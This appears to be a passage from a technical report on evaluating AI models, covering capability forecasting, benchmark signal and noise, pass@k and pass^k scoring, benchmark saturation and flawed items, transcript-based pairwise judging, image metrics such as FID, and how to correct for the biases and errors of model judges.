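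Curve-fitting doesn't help if every small model scores zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by adding hints so that small models can solve some of the items. It then fits a single curve to accuracy as a function of compute and the amount of help. Setting the help to zero gives the forecast for a larger model on the original test.

Another option is to measure how well a model predicts a good solution, even if the model can't write one itself. Patel and colleagues feed a model an expert's solution and record statistics at each token, such as whether the expert's choice was among the model's five most probable tokens. A weighted combination of 80 such statistics ranked the 18 reasoning models with an average correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks not used to choose the weights, compared with 0.54 for the best single statistic. The method takes little compute because the model doesn't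 have to generate anything, but choosing the weights requires known scores for some models on other benchmarks.

Forecasts can also go out of date as training methods improve. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest accuracy that developers can typically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. Estimates based on earlier models also fit later ones well on four of six benchmarks. In mathematical reasoning, the attainable score kept rising for the same compute, so a forecast based on last year's models would probably be too low. Forecasters can also fit scaling laws to an estimate of a model's underlying ability, or extrapolate over calendar time instead of compute.

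### Picking benchmarks by signal and noise

Often a developer only needs to know which of two options is better. Typically, they train one small model on each of two datasets, then train the large model on the dataset that gave the better small model. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this works using decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that small and large models rank in the same order. Random guessing would give about 50%.

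They propose a cheap way to predict which benchmarks will do well:

signal = (highest model score − lowest model score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few scores during training / mean of those scores

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

The signal is the range of scores among models trained with similar amounts of compute, divided by the mean score. The noise is the standard deviation of a model's score across checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training, also divided by the mean score. Suppose scores on benchmark A range from 30% to 50% with a mean of 40%, and the standard deviation between checkpoints is 4 points. The signal is 20/40 = 0.5, the noise is 4/40 = 0.1 and the ratio of signal to noise is 5. On benchmark B the scores range only from 58% to 62% with a mean of 60%, but the standard deviation is 0.2 points. Its ratio is 20,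 so B is the better guide even though its scores are closer together.

Heineman and colleagues tested the idea with models trained on 25 different datasets, using models of 60 to 750 million parameters to predict the ranking at 1 billion. The signal-to-noise ratio explained about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks. Signal alone and noise alone had little correlation with decision accuracy.

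The same calculation can improve an existing benchmark. On MMLU, the 16 subjects with the highest ratios gave a decision accuracy 2.6 percentage points higher than the full set of 57. Some of the discarded subjects were probably badly made, since 10 of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Averaging scores over several checkpoints also raised decision accuracy on a 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%.

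The largest gains came from replacing the usual strict score with bits per byte on the correct answers. These results are for models with 150 million parameters predicting the ranking at 1 billion, with the ratio measured at the larger size:

| Benchmark | Ratio, strict score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, strict score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
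| Minerva MATH (harder maths) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |

With strict scoring, an experiment on either maths benchmark was about as informative as a coin toss, because the small models could solve almost none of the problems. Bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks. It also reduced forecasting error on 73% of them, but increased it sharply on some others, such as the reading test SQuAD, where it rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

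Decision accuracy is calculated using the same score for small and large models, so some of the improvement may only show that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large ones. But Patel and colleagues cite separate work in which likelihood-based scores from small models predicted the ranking of larger ones with 0.01% of the compute. A high signal-to-noise ratio, meanwhile, makes a benchmark useful for experiments only if the benchmark already measures the right thing. The number of words in an answer, for example, could have an excellent ratio without measuring reasoning at all.

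### Success over repeated attempts

Because a model's answers vary, an evaluator also has to decide how many attempts count. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, there are three common scores:

| Score | Formula | p = 1%, k = 100 | p = 90%, k = 10 | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | p | 1% | 90% | Whether a user will get a good answer first time |
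| At least one success in k attempts (pass@k) | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 63% | Almost 100% | Whether to generate many answers and let a checker pick one |
| Success in all k attempts (pass^k) | p^k | Almost 0% | 35% | Whether to let the system work unsupervised |

A model that finds a proof once in 100 attempts is useful if software can recognise the valid proof, so the natural score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k is also the natural score for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker who can try 100 times needs to succeed only once. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, because a company needs its agent to handle the same request correctly every time.

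Evaluators should apply the formulas to each task separately and then average the results. A model with a single-attempt score of 50% might always solve half the tasks and never solve the others, in which case both pass@10 and pass^10 are 50%. If it has an even chance on every task, pass@10 is 99.9% and pass^10 is 0.1%. Real models fall in between. Astra's 88.0% on SRE-Bench, for instance, would have risen to 99.98% within four attempts if every task had the same success rate. OpenAI reported 99.2%, so some tasks must be harder for the model than others.

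*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, shows how much a score can depend on whether a model must succeed once or every time. In one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54% of tasks and all three times on 31%. In another group of 18 tasks, it failed all three attempts at every task, so more attempts would probably not help much there.

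Evaluators don't know p and have to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. Simply putting the observed success rate into the formula underestimates pass@k, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains. With n attempts at a task and c successes, the unbiased estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the simple formula puts pass@5 at 83% and the unbiased one gives 92%. The simple formula errs in the other direction for pass^k. With 9 successes in 10, it puts pass^5 at 59%, compared with an unbiased estimate of 50%.

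Both estimates require n to be at least k, so testing gets expensive as k grows. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports a test of business software agents with 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks, or 10,140 runs per model. The attempts also must not affect each other, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) specifies. For example, if an agent refunds a customer on its first attempt, the evaluator has to restore the account before the second.

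The formula for pass^k is the same as the one for getting every token right, so it can also make steady progress look sudden. Raising the success rate per attempt from 90% to 99% raises pass^10 from 35% to 90%. Forecasting the success rate on each task and calculating pass^k from that is safer than extrapolating pass^k itself.

### A rule for choosing

Evaluators should forecast with a smooth score and report it beside the strict score that users care about. A team building a coding agent, for instance, could compare its small models by bits per byte on reference solutions, after checking that this score ranks some finished models in the same order as their success rates. The team would report single-attempt success for the release decision, plus pass^k if customers will run the agent unsupervised. If the provider of a commercial model doesn't reveal token probabilities, evaluators can use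 the share of software tests passed or the success rate over many attempts as the smooth score.

If bits per byte improves while the success rate stays at zero, the models may be getting closer to solving the tasks, and the team has a reason to keep scaling. If the success rate suddenly jumps, the team should check the smooth score before announcing a new ability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends also separating the results by difficulty and varying the prompts. If the two scores still conflict for a finished model, the team should use the success rate to decide whether to release it, because customers will receive whole answers.

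## Building test items that still separate stronger models

A test item separates two models only if one of them is more likely to solve it than the other. Items that every model solves or every model fails therefore don't help compare them. Next year's models will solve many of the items that today's best model fails, so a benchmark built to last needs plenty of those items.

The table shows three successive models with invented solve rates, and two tests that an evaluator might build from the same pool of items.

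| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Medium items | 60% | 90% | 98% |
| Hard items | 5% | 30% | 70% |
| Test 1 (50 easy, 50 medium) | 79% | 94.5% | 99% |
| Test 2 (50 medium, 50 hard) | 32.5% | 60% | 84% |

Test 1 seems suitably difficult while Model A is the best available. Model B scores 15.5 points higher than A, but Model C scores only 4.5 points higher than B, a gap that chance could produce on a test of 100 items. C is much better than B, since it solves more than twice as many of the hard items, and it scores 24 points higher on Test 2. Someone who saw only the Test 1 scores would conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

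AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems, barely separates GPT-5.2 from Gemini 3 Pro Preview. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives their scores as 96.88% and 96.68%. One problem is worth 3.3 points, so the 0.2-point gap is about 6% of the value of a single problem.

A test can also be too hard. The best score on FrontierMath Erdős is 3%, which leaves very little room to rank the other systems. A mix of easier and harder items is safer, provided the hardest are well beyond the current best model.

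### How common saturation is

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Mubashara Akhtar, Anka Reuel and colleagues recorded 14 properties of 60 text benchmarks, including their age, size and who wrote the items. They drew most of the benchmarks from developers' model reports. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest anyone has observed. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that highest score, they call the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model might still pull ahead.

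To measure this, they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ on a test with n items:

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

saturation index = e^(−R²)

SE is the standard error, an estimate of how much a score would vary by chance. The index is close to 1 when chance could explain the differences among the top five scores, and close to 0 when the scores are far apart. On a test with 400 items where the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%, the index is 0.93. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or above as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

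That "nearly half" depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual standard error divides by n, but this one divides by √n to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. With the usual formula, the index in the example falls from 0.93 to 0.24, which counts as low saturation. When the researchers applied the usual formula to all 60 benchmarks, the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are, so some of the 29 may have stagnated rather than saturated. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks saturate first than about how many are saturated.

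Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although this difference was not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula for the saturation index includes the number of test items. Open-ended tests were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months newer on average.

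One study found that benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. This is a correlation, and expert writing probably delays saturation rather than preventing it. The study gives ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as an example of an expert-written test that remained unsaturated, but by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*.

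Saturation isn't always a fault. If a benchmark is valid and the models all score near its ceiling, they can do the task, and the evaluator can replace the test with a harder one.

### What private items protect against

Keeping test data private made no measurable difference to saturation in the study, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four had been saturated, the data would have been consistent with a true saturation rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The study shows little about private tests, except that privacy does not always prevent saturation.

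Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, has moved strongly toward private test items. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks. Version 5, released in October 2026, gives 60% of the weight to private test sets or hidden answers, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* by the Chinese technology site IT之家. One example, described in the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, is a private set of 657 office tasks that models carry out in simulated business software.

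Some models did much worse on the new version. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had scored 45 in September, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, but scored 32 on version 5. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both versions. IT之家 reports that the gap between the leader and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12, or to 26 counting only models whose weights had already been released. It attributes this to the loss of gains developers had made by optimising for public questions.

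The two findings are compatible because memorised answers and real progress raise scores in different ways. Suppose Model A can solve 60% of the items on a public test by reasoning, but has seen 30% of them in training and remembers the answers. It scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%. Model B can solve 70% and has seen none, so it scores 70% and ranks below A. On a private test of the same difficulty, A scores 60% and B scores 70%, so B correctly ranks above A. But if the next generation can solve 98% of such items, the private test saturates just as the public one would. Scores on version 5 are already rising. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports a score of 65 for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2.

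It is less clear how much of the widening gap on version 5 comes from contamination. Artificial Analysis also changed some of the scoring rules and the tasks, giving much more weight to long practical work. One of the widest gaps is on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult academic questions that Artificial Analysis lists as not private. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it, and the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 37%. The open models may simply be weaker at the new tasks. A cleaner check would give the same models public and private items drawn from the same pool, as Epoch AI's comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro roughly did.

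When test items are kept private, outsiders can't check them for mistakes or judge whether they measure what the evaluator claims. The items also become less private with use, since an evaluator who tests a commercial model normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers.

### Wrong items put a cap on the score

Mistakes in a test matter more as models improve. If a benchmark has 1,000 items and the answer key is wrong on 30 of them, a model that answers every item correctly scores 97%. To score 98%, a model would have to give the same wrong answer as the key on at least 10 items.

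When 30 items in a 1,000-item test have wrong answers in the key, rankings above 97% can put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one. If Model A solves all 970 sound items, it scores 97.0%. Model B solves only 960 of them but memorised 20 of the wrong answers when it saw the test during training, so it scores 98.0%.

The cap also distorts scores below 97%. A model that solves 98% of the sound items scores about 95%, and 30 of its 49 failures are on broken items. Anyone who studies those failures to find out what the model can't do will mostly be studying errors in the test. When models solved only half of the sound items, broken items accounted for about 6% of the failures.

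SWE-bench Verified had this problem on a larger scale. It consists of 500 real issues from open-source software projects, and a model passes an item if its code changes pass a set of automatic tests. OpenAI audited the 138 issues that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those 82 issues make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that wrote correct code every time could score as little as 84%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* cites the audit as an example of a plateau caused by the test rather than the models. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the projects in training.

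Test items written by experts can still contain errors, like those in 42% of FrontierMath problems. Very hard items are especially prone to errors because few people can check them.

Auditing the items that strong models fail is an efficient way to find broken items, since they are concentrated there. But this misses tests so lax that they accept wrong answers, so evaluators should also check a sample of the items that models get right.

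### Ways to extend a test's life

The most direct method is to commission harder items from experts, as Epoch AI did for Tier 4. This is slow and expensive, and it tends to produce small tests, where one item can move the score by two points or more.

Keeping only the hardest items of an existing test takes less work. Artificial Analysis does this with CritPt, using 40 of its 70 physics research problems. However, filtering also concentrates the broken items. If an evaluator cuts the 1,000-item test above to the 200 items that models fail most often, nearly all 30 broken items will remain. They will then make up about 15% of the test, lowering the cap from 97% to about 85%. The evaluator therefore has to audit the items before filtering them.

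Stricter marking can widen the score gap between strong models without new items. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long professional documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 marking criteria, and an answer must meet every criterion for its task. With 13 criteria per task and independent errors, a model that meets each criterion 95% of the time would pass about 51% of the tasks, and one that meets each 99% of the time would pass about 88%, so a 4-point difference becomes a 37-point one. However, strict marking also magnifies errors in the criteria. If 1% of the criteria are wrong, about 12% of the tasks become impossible to pass.

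Software can generate variants of a test item by changing its details. For example, a program can use one compound-interest template to produce thousands of questions with different amounts and rates, along with their answers. Each new item takes almost no work, but someone has to check every template because an error in it affects all its variants. Variants prevent a model from succeeding by memorising answers, but they don't challenge a model that has learned the method, because changing the numbers doesn't make the problem harder. In the study of 60 benchmarks, the 14 built from templates did not differ significantly from the rest in saturation. Fully synthetic benchmarks had low saturation, but they were also new, which may explain the result.

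Regularly replacing old items with recent ones also works better against contamination than against improvement in the models. LiveCodeBench, a coding test, adds new problems continually, yet Artificial Analysis dropped it from its index in January 2026, along with two other older tests, AIME 2025 and MMLU-Pro. Those changes reduced the top score from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) also dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as saturated. Version 5 of the index came less than two months later.

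Every refresh of a test requires new items and new checks, and the new scores can't be compared with earlier ones. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index to compare models released since November 2022.

In adversarial collection, people try to write questions that a current model gets wrong, and the evaluator keeps the ones that succeed. Dynabench is the best-known example. The method guarantees questions that are hard for at least that model, but it needs a steady supply of writers. It also makes that model look worse than its rivals, because it failed every question in the test. Writing against several models at once reduces this bias.

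Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers, whichever method they use, decide in advance when to revise or retire a test. For example, an evaluator could commit to adding harder items once the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models is no larger than the noise.

### Recovering information from solved items

New items often arrive too late. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether, in the meantime, an AI judge can tell which of two models is stronger by reading their transcripts (the full records of their reasoning, messages and use of tools). The transcripts may differ even when both models solve an item and get the same score. Similarly, a chess coach can often tell which of two players is stronger by listening to them explain the same winning move.

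The researchers simulated saturation using past models. For each half-year, they treated the previous half-year's models as references of known ability and tried to estimate the ability of the newer target models. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest references all solved it. The methods under test received only correct transcripts, from up to 100 saturated items. The researchers then measured each target's real ability on the remaining, harder items using item response theory, a statistical model that puts ability and difficulty on one scale. On that scale, the top coding model's ability rose from 0.87 in early 2025 to 1.91 in early 2026.

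The main experiment covered 16 target models from late 2025 and early 2026 in science, maths, coding and cybersecurity. Since every transcript was correct, the score alone couldn't distinguish the targets. The baseline therefore gave every target the average ability of the references.

The most successful method was pairwise judging. A language model reads correct transcripts from two models on the same item and picks the one it thinks came from the more capable model. It does this in both orders, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. If the target wins w out of n comparisons with a reference model, then

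ℓ = ln((w + 1) / (n − w + 1))

estimated ability = reference's ability + ℓ / k

Here k describes how sharply the judge responds to differences in ability, and the researchers estimate it from comparisons between references. If a target wins 30 of 40 comparisons, ℓ is 1.04. For illustration, if k is 1.5 and the reference's ability is 0.50, the target's estimated ability is 1.19. The method averages these estimates over all the references and benchmarks, giving more weight to benchmarks where the judge is more consistent.

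| Domain | Squared error, score-only baseline | Squared error, pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Maths | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging reduced the squared error by a factor of about 5.3 overall. Having the judge rate one transcript at a time from 1 to 10 gave an error of 1.01, as did a method based on text embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's content). Counting simple features such as length, hedging words and tool calls gave an error of 0.86. After accounting for the uncertainty in each method's predictions, only pairwise judging beat the baseline significantly overall. Within single domains, it did so only in coding and cybersecurity.

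The baseline is easy to beat because it treats new models as no better than old ones. In coding, average ability rose by about 1.2 between early and late 2025, which accounts for more than half of the baseline's error in that period. A baseline that included this exact rise would still have had a squared error of at least 0.6, compared with 0.17 for the judge, so the transcripts evidently contain information about which of the new models are stronger.

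However, the estimates are too rough to rank models of similar ability. The squared error for science in early 2026 was 0.25, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.5 on the ability scale. The eight science targets in that period spanned only about 0.54 on that scale.

In one published example, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-5.2 both answered a quantum mechanics question correctly. The judge preferred GLM-5.2 in both presentation orders because it derived a result that gpt-oss-20b, the weaker model, had only recalled. This was the right choice, but the judge missed a small mathematical error in the derivation. When the judge rated the two transcripts separately, it gave both 6 out of 10.

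The useful information is spread through the transcripts, and removing any one third of them usually did little harm. Removing the models' reasoning did much more harm, raising the error in coding from 0.18 to 0.62. This could be a serious limitation, since developers of commercial models usually hide the reasoning. Even so, pairwise judging without the reasoning beat the baseline every time on six commercial models tested in coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

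The method failed badly on the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In maths, judges from late 2024 underestimated the five reasoning models of early 2025 by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The squared error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for the three ordinary models of the same period, and hiding the reasoning text reduced it only to 3.37. In four of ten maths and science tests going back to early 2024, pairwise judging did not improve on the baseline. Predictions were also poor when the reference models were old. Using 2023 models to predict science ability in early 2026 gave an error of 10.39.

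The headline result also depends on a loose definition of saturation. Weaker models still failed some of the "saturated" items, which may have made it easier to tell strong and weak solutions apart. When the researchers kept only the items that every reference and target model solved, the judge's error rose from 19% of the baseline's to 49%. In science, the judge did slightly worse than the baseline. This stricter set is closer to real saturation, so in practice the method is more likely to halve the error than to cut it fivefold.

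Pairwise judging cost $55 to $105 per half-year of models, much less than writing new expert items, and in coding and cybersecurity about $6 worth of comparisons was enough to beat the baseline. An evaluator could reasonably use it for a first estimate while harder items are being written, but shouldn't rely on it to decide that a new kind of model needs no extra safeguards, because those are the models it has underestimated.

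## Grading open-ended output when the model may outdo the grader

Harder test items need graders that can mark the answers. For open-ended output such as summaries, business plans and pictures, evaluators have four main kinds of grader, listed here from cheapest to most expensive.

| Grader | What it can verify | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Exact properties, such as whether code passes its tests | When good output takes a form that the check's designer didn't expect |
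| Model judge with a rubric (a list of marking criteria) | Whether an answer meets criteria that the judge can apply | When the judged model is about as good as the judge, or better |
| Crowd votes | Which answer people prefer | When both answers look right to a non-specialist |
| Experts | Whether specialised work is correct | When the work takes too long to check, or the experts disagree |

Simple rules can give wrong results even on routine matters. Arena, which runs public leaderboards for AI models, used rules to count how often an AI agent's commands failed through the agent's own mistake. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the rules flagged some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed some real errors. In October 2026, Arena replaced them with a model judge that takes into account the purpose and outcome of each command.

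### Image generation and an outgrown metric

For years researchers have graded image generators with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones. The evaluator runs about 50,000 images of each kind through Inception-V3, an image-recognition network that turns each image into 2,048 numbers called features. FID then compares the features' averages, μ, and their covariances, Σ, which describe how the features vary together:

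FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and generated ones have 5.5 and 1, the distance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. A lower distance is better. The second term penalises a model whose images are all alike, even if each one looks good.

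Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared FID and other metrics with human judgment. They paid more than 1,000 people to judge whether images were real or fake, using images from 41 models and from the models' training data. A higher error rate means that a model's images are more realistic. None of the existing metrics correlated strongly with this error rate over some 207,000 responses. People found diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, the most realistic on three of the four datasets and tied with other designs on the fourth, which consisted of faces. FID often ranked diffusion models below GANs, an older design that trains a generator against a network that detects fakes.

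The main problem seems to be the features. Inception-V3 learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, so it can ignore whatever doesn't help with that. In portraits, the areas that most affected FID were typically not part of the person's face, and in bedrooms they were concentrated on one object. This probably mattered less when generated images had faults that almost any set of features would detect. Stein and colleagues also found that diffusion models were not losing points for a lack of variety.

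Replacing Inception-V3 with DINOv2, a network trained on a large, varied set of images without category labels, while keeping the same formula brought the rankings into line with people's judgments. But a model that copied its training images would still get an excellent score, and none of the metrics for detecting memorisation worked properly.

FID was still a standard metric in research papers in 2025, partly because it allows comparison with older results. Neither version checks whether an image matches its prompt, so comparisons of commercial image generators rely heavily on blind votes between two images made from the same prompt. The real-or-fake test also can't separate better models once people are wrong about half the time, because they are then guessing.

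### Model judges and their biases

Most evaluators of open-ended text now use a model judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of the method, describes two main formats, in which the judge either picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer. Comparing pairs requires many more judgments as models are added, since 50 models make 1,225 pairs. Single scores can miss small differences, and they may shift if the judge changes.

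*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) lists biases that researchers have measured in models used as graders. These models rate their own output above that of other models, favour long answers and answers with lists regardless of quality, and change their verdicts when the options are reordered. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini strongly preferred whichever answer came second.

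Some of these biases are fairly easy to reduce. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tested judges on seven types of bias. Claude Opus 4.6 scored above 95% on three of them without help. Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model, scored 76.4% on the test for length bias, and 91.6% after researchers asked it to critique its own verdict for that bias. Gemma's score on authority bias rose from 51.0% to 74.8% when the instructions described the bias.

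Extra comparisons don't help much if the judge is biased. In one experiment in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, a Llama model made 120 comparisons to find the best candidates in a set, and found 50% of them. Choosing the comparisons more cleverly raised this to only 51%, because it made the wrong ranking more precise. Correcting for the bias instead raised it to 61%, and doing both raised it to 82%.

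A judge without these biases can still measure the wrong thing. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues question four common assumptions about model judges: that they can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, scale, and are cheap. Researchers usually defend the first assumption by showing that judges' scores correlate with human ratings. This check of convergent validity works only if the human ratings are valid.

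Chehbouni and colleagues use the example of SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries that researchers often use to validate judges. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later studies had judges rate summaries singly or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, with different definitions of fluency or none. A correlation between the judge's ratings and the annotators' therefore doesn't show that both were rating the same quality. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that judges confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance.

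A judge's agreement with people can also come from superficial cues. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) trained a simple predictor on the surface form of answers. The predictor reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. Agreement with 70% of those votes is therefore very little evidence that a judge assesses more than surface form. Evaluators should report a simple predictor's agreement alongside the judge's.

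The critique is strongest for loosely defined qualities such as fluency. It is weaker for specific rubric criteria, such as whether a summary gives the correct date, because people can easily agree on the answer and check the judge's accuracy.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge flags sycophantic replies. Its sensitivity is the share of sycophantic replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. The observed rate is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

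observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, an observed rate of 12% means a true rate of (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or about 8%. The same judge gives these results at other true rates:

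| True rate | Observed rate | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.0% | 18% |
| 8% | 11.8% | 39% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 98% |

When a behaviour is rare, most flagged replies are false alarms. If a developer halves the true rate from 1% to 0.5%, the observed rate falls only from 5.9% to 5.4%, which looks like almost no progress. Improving the judge's specificity helps much more than improving its sensitivity. At a true rate of 1%, raising the specificity to 99% lowers the observed rate to 1.9%, while raising the sensitivity to 100% changes it to 6.0%. A person can often check the flagged replies. At a true rate of 1%, the original judge would flag about 585 of 10,000 replies, of which 90 would be real cases.

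*Noisy but Valid* (2026) explains that a pass mark needs the same adjustment. A company that will release a model only if fewer than 1% of its replies are sycophantic should compare this judge's raw figure with 5.9%, and then allow for sampling error.

Evaluators have to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from replies that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. For an observed rate p on n replies, with m₁ labelled examples of the behaviour and m₀ labelled examples without it, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate θ as

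[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

With 2,000 replies, an observed rate of 12%, and 200 labels each for replies with and without the behaviour, the corrected rate is 8.2%, with a 95% margin of about ±3.7 percentage points. Most of that margin comes from uncertainty about the specificity. Using 360 of the 400 labels on replies without the behaviour and 40 on replies with it would cut the margin to about ±3.1 points. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first, then dividing the remaining labels this way.

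The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on every model. Suppose an evaluator measures the judge's accuracy on an old model, and a new model writes in a warmer style that lowers the judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.90. If the true rate of sycophancy is 8% for both models, the judge flags 16.4% of the new model's replies. Applying the old correction gives 13.4%, so sycophancy seems to have risen by more than half when it hasn't changed.

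Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a judge's accuracy can vary greatly between the models it grades. He measures a judge's quality as J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's. In this comparison, correcting one model's score with the judge's error rates on the other could rank the wrong model higher with apparent confidence.

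Because the formula divides by J, a small J magnifies any error in the labels. Fiedler recommends labelling some answers from every model and reporting J for each. He also found that an alternative, prediction-powered inference, was more stable. It measures the judge's average error on a labelled sample of one model's answers and uses that error to adjust the judge's score on the rest.

### How many human labels a judge can save

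Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many trusted human labels a judge can replace. If the judge agrees with those labels no more often than the judged model answers correctly, even the best unbiased correction for the judge's errors can at most halve the number of labels needed. An evaluator who would need 1,000 labels without a judge would still need at least 500 with such a judge, however many answers it grades.

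The proof depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the trusted labels. No unbiased method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). When the judge is no better than the model, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the factor is at most 2. The result assumes that labels mark answers as right or wrong, that the labeled items are chosen randomly, and that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. A similar limit holds for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts.

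Uncorrected verdicts can be much worse than uninformative, because they can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right plus 5 more, and Model B gets the 80 right plus 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks correct answers as mistakes and mistakes as correct. It therefore gives A 95% and B 85%, when their true scores are 85% and 95%. Real models don't overlap this neatly, but Dorner and colleagues found that rankings were badly out of order when Llama 3 70B, with 79% accuracy on MMLU, graded the ten best models on that test.

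In the experiments, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two on MT-Bench. On MMLU, it exceeded a factor of two only when leading models graded much weaker ones. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof applies equally to newer models and to crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they grade.

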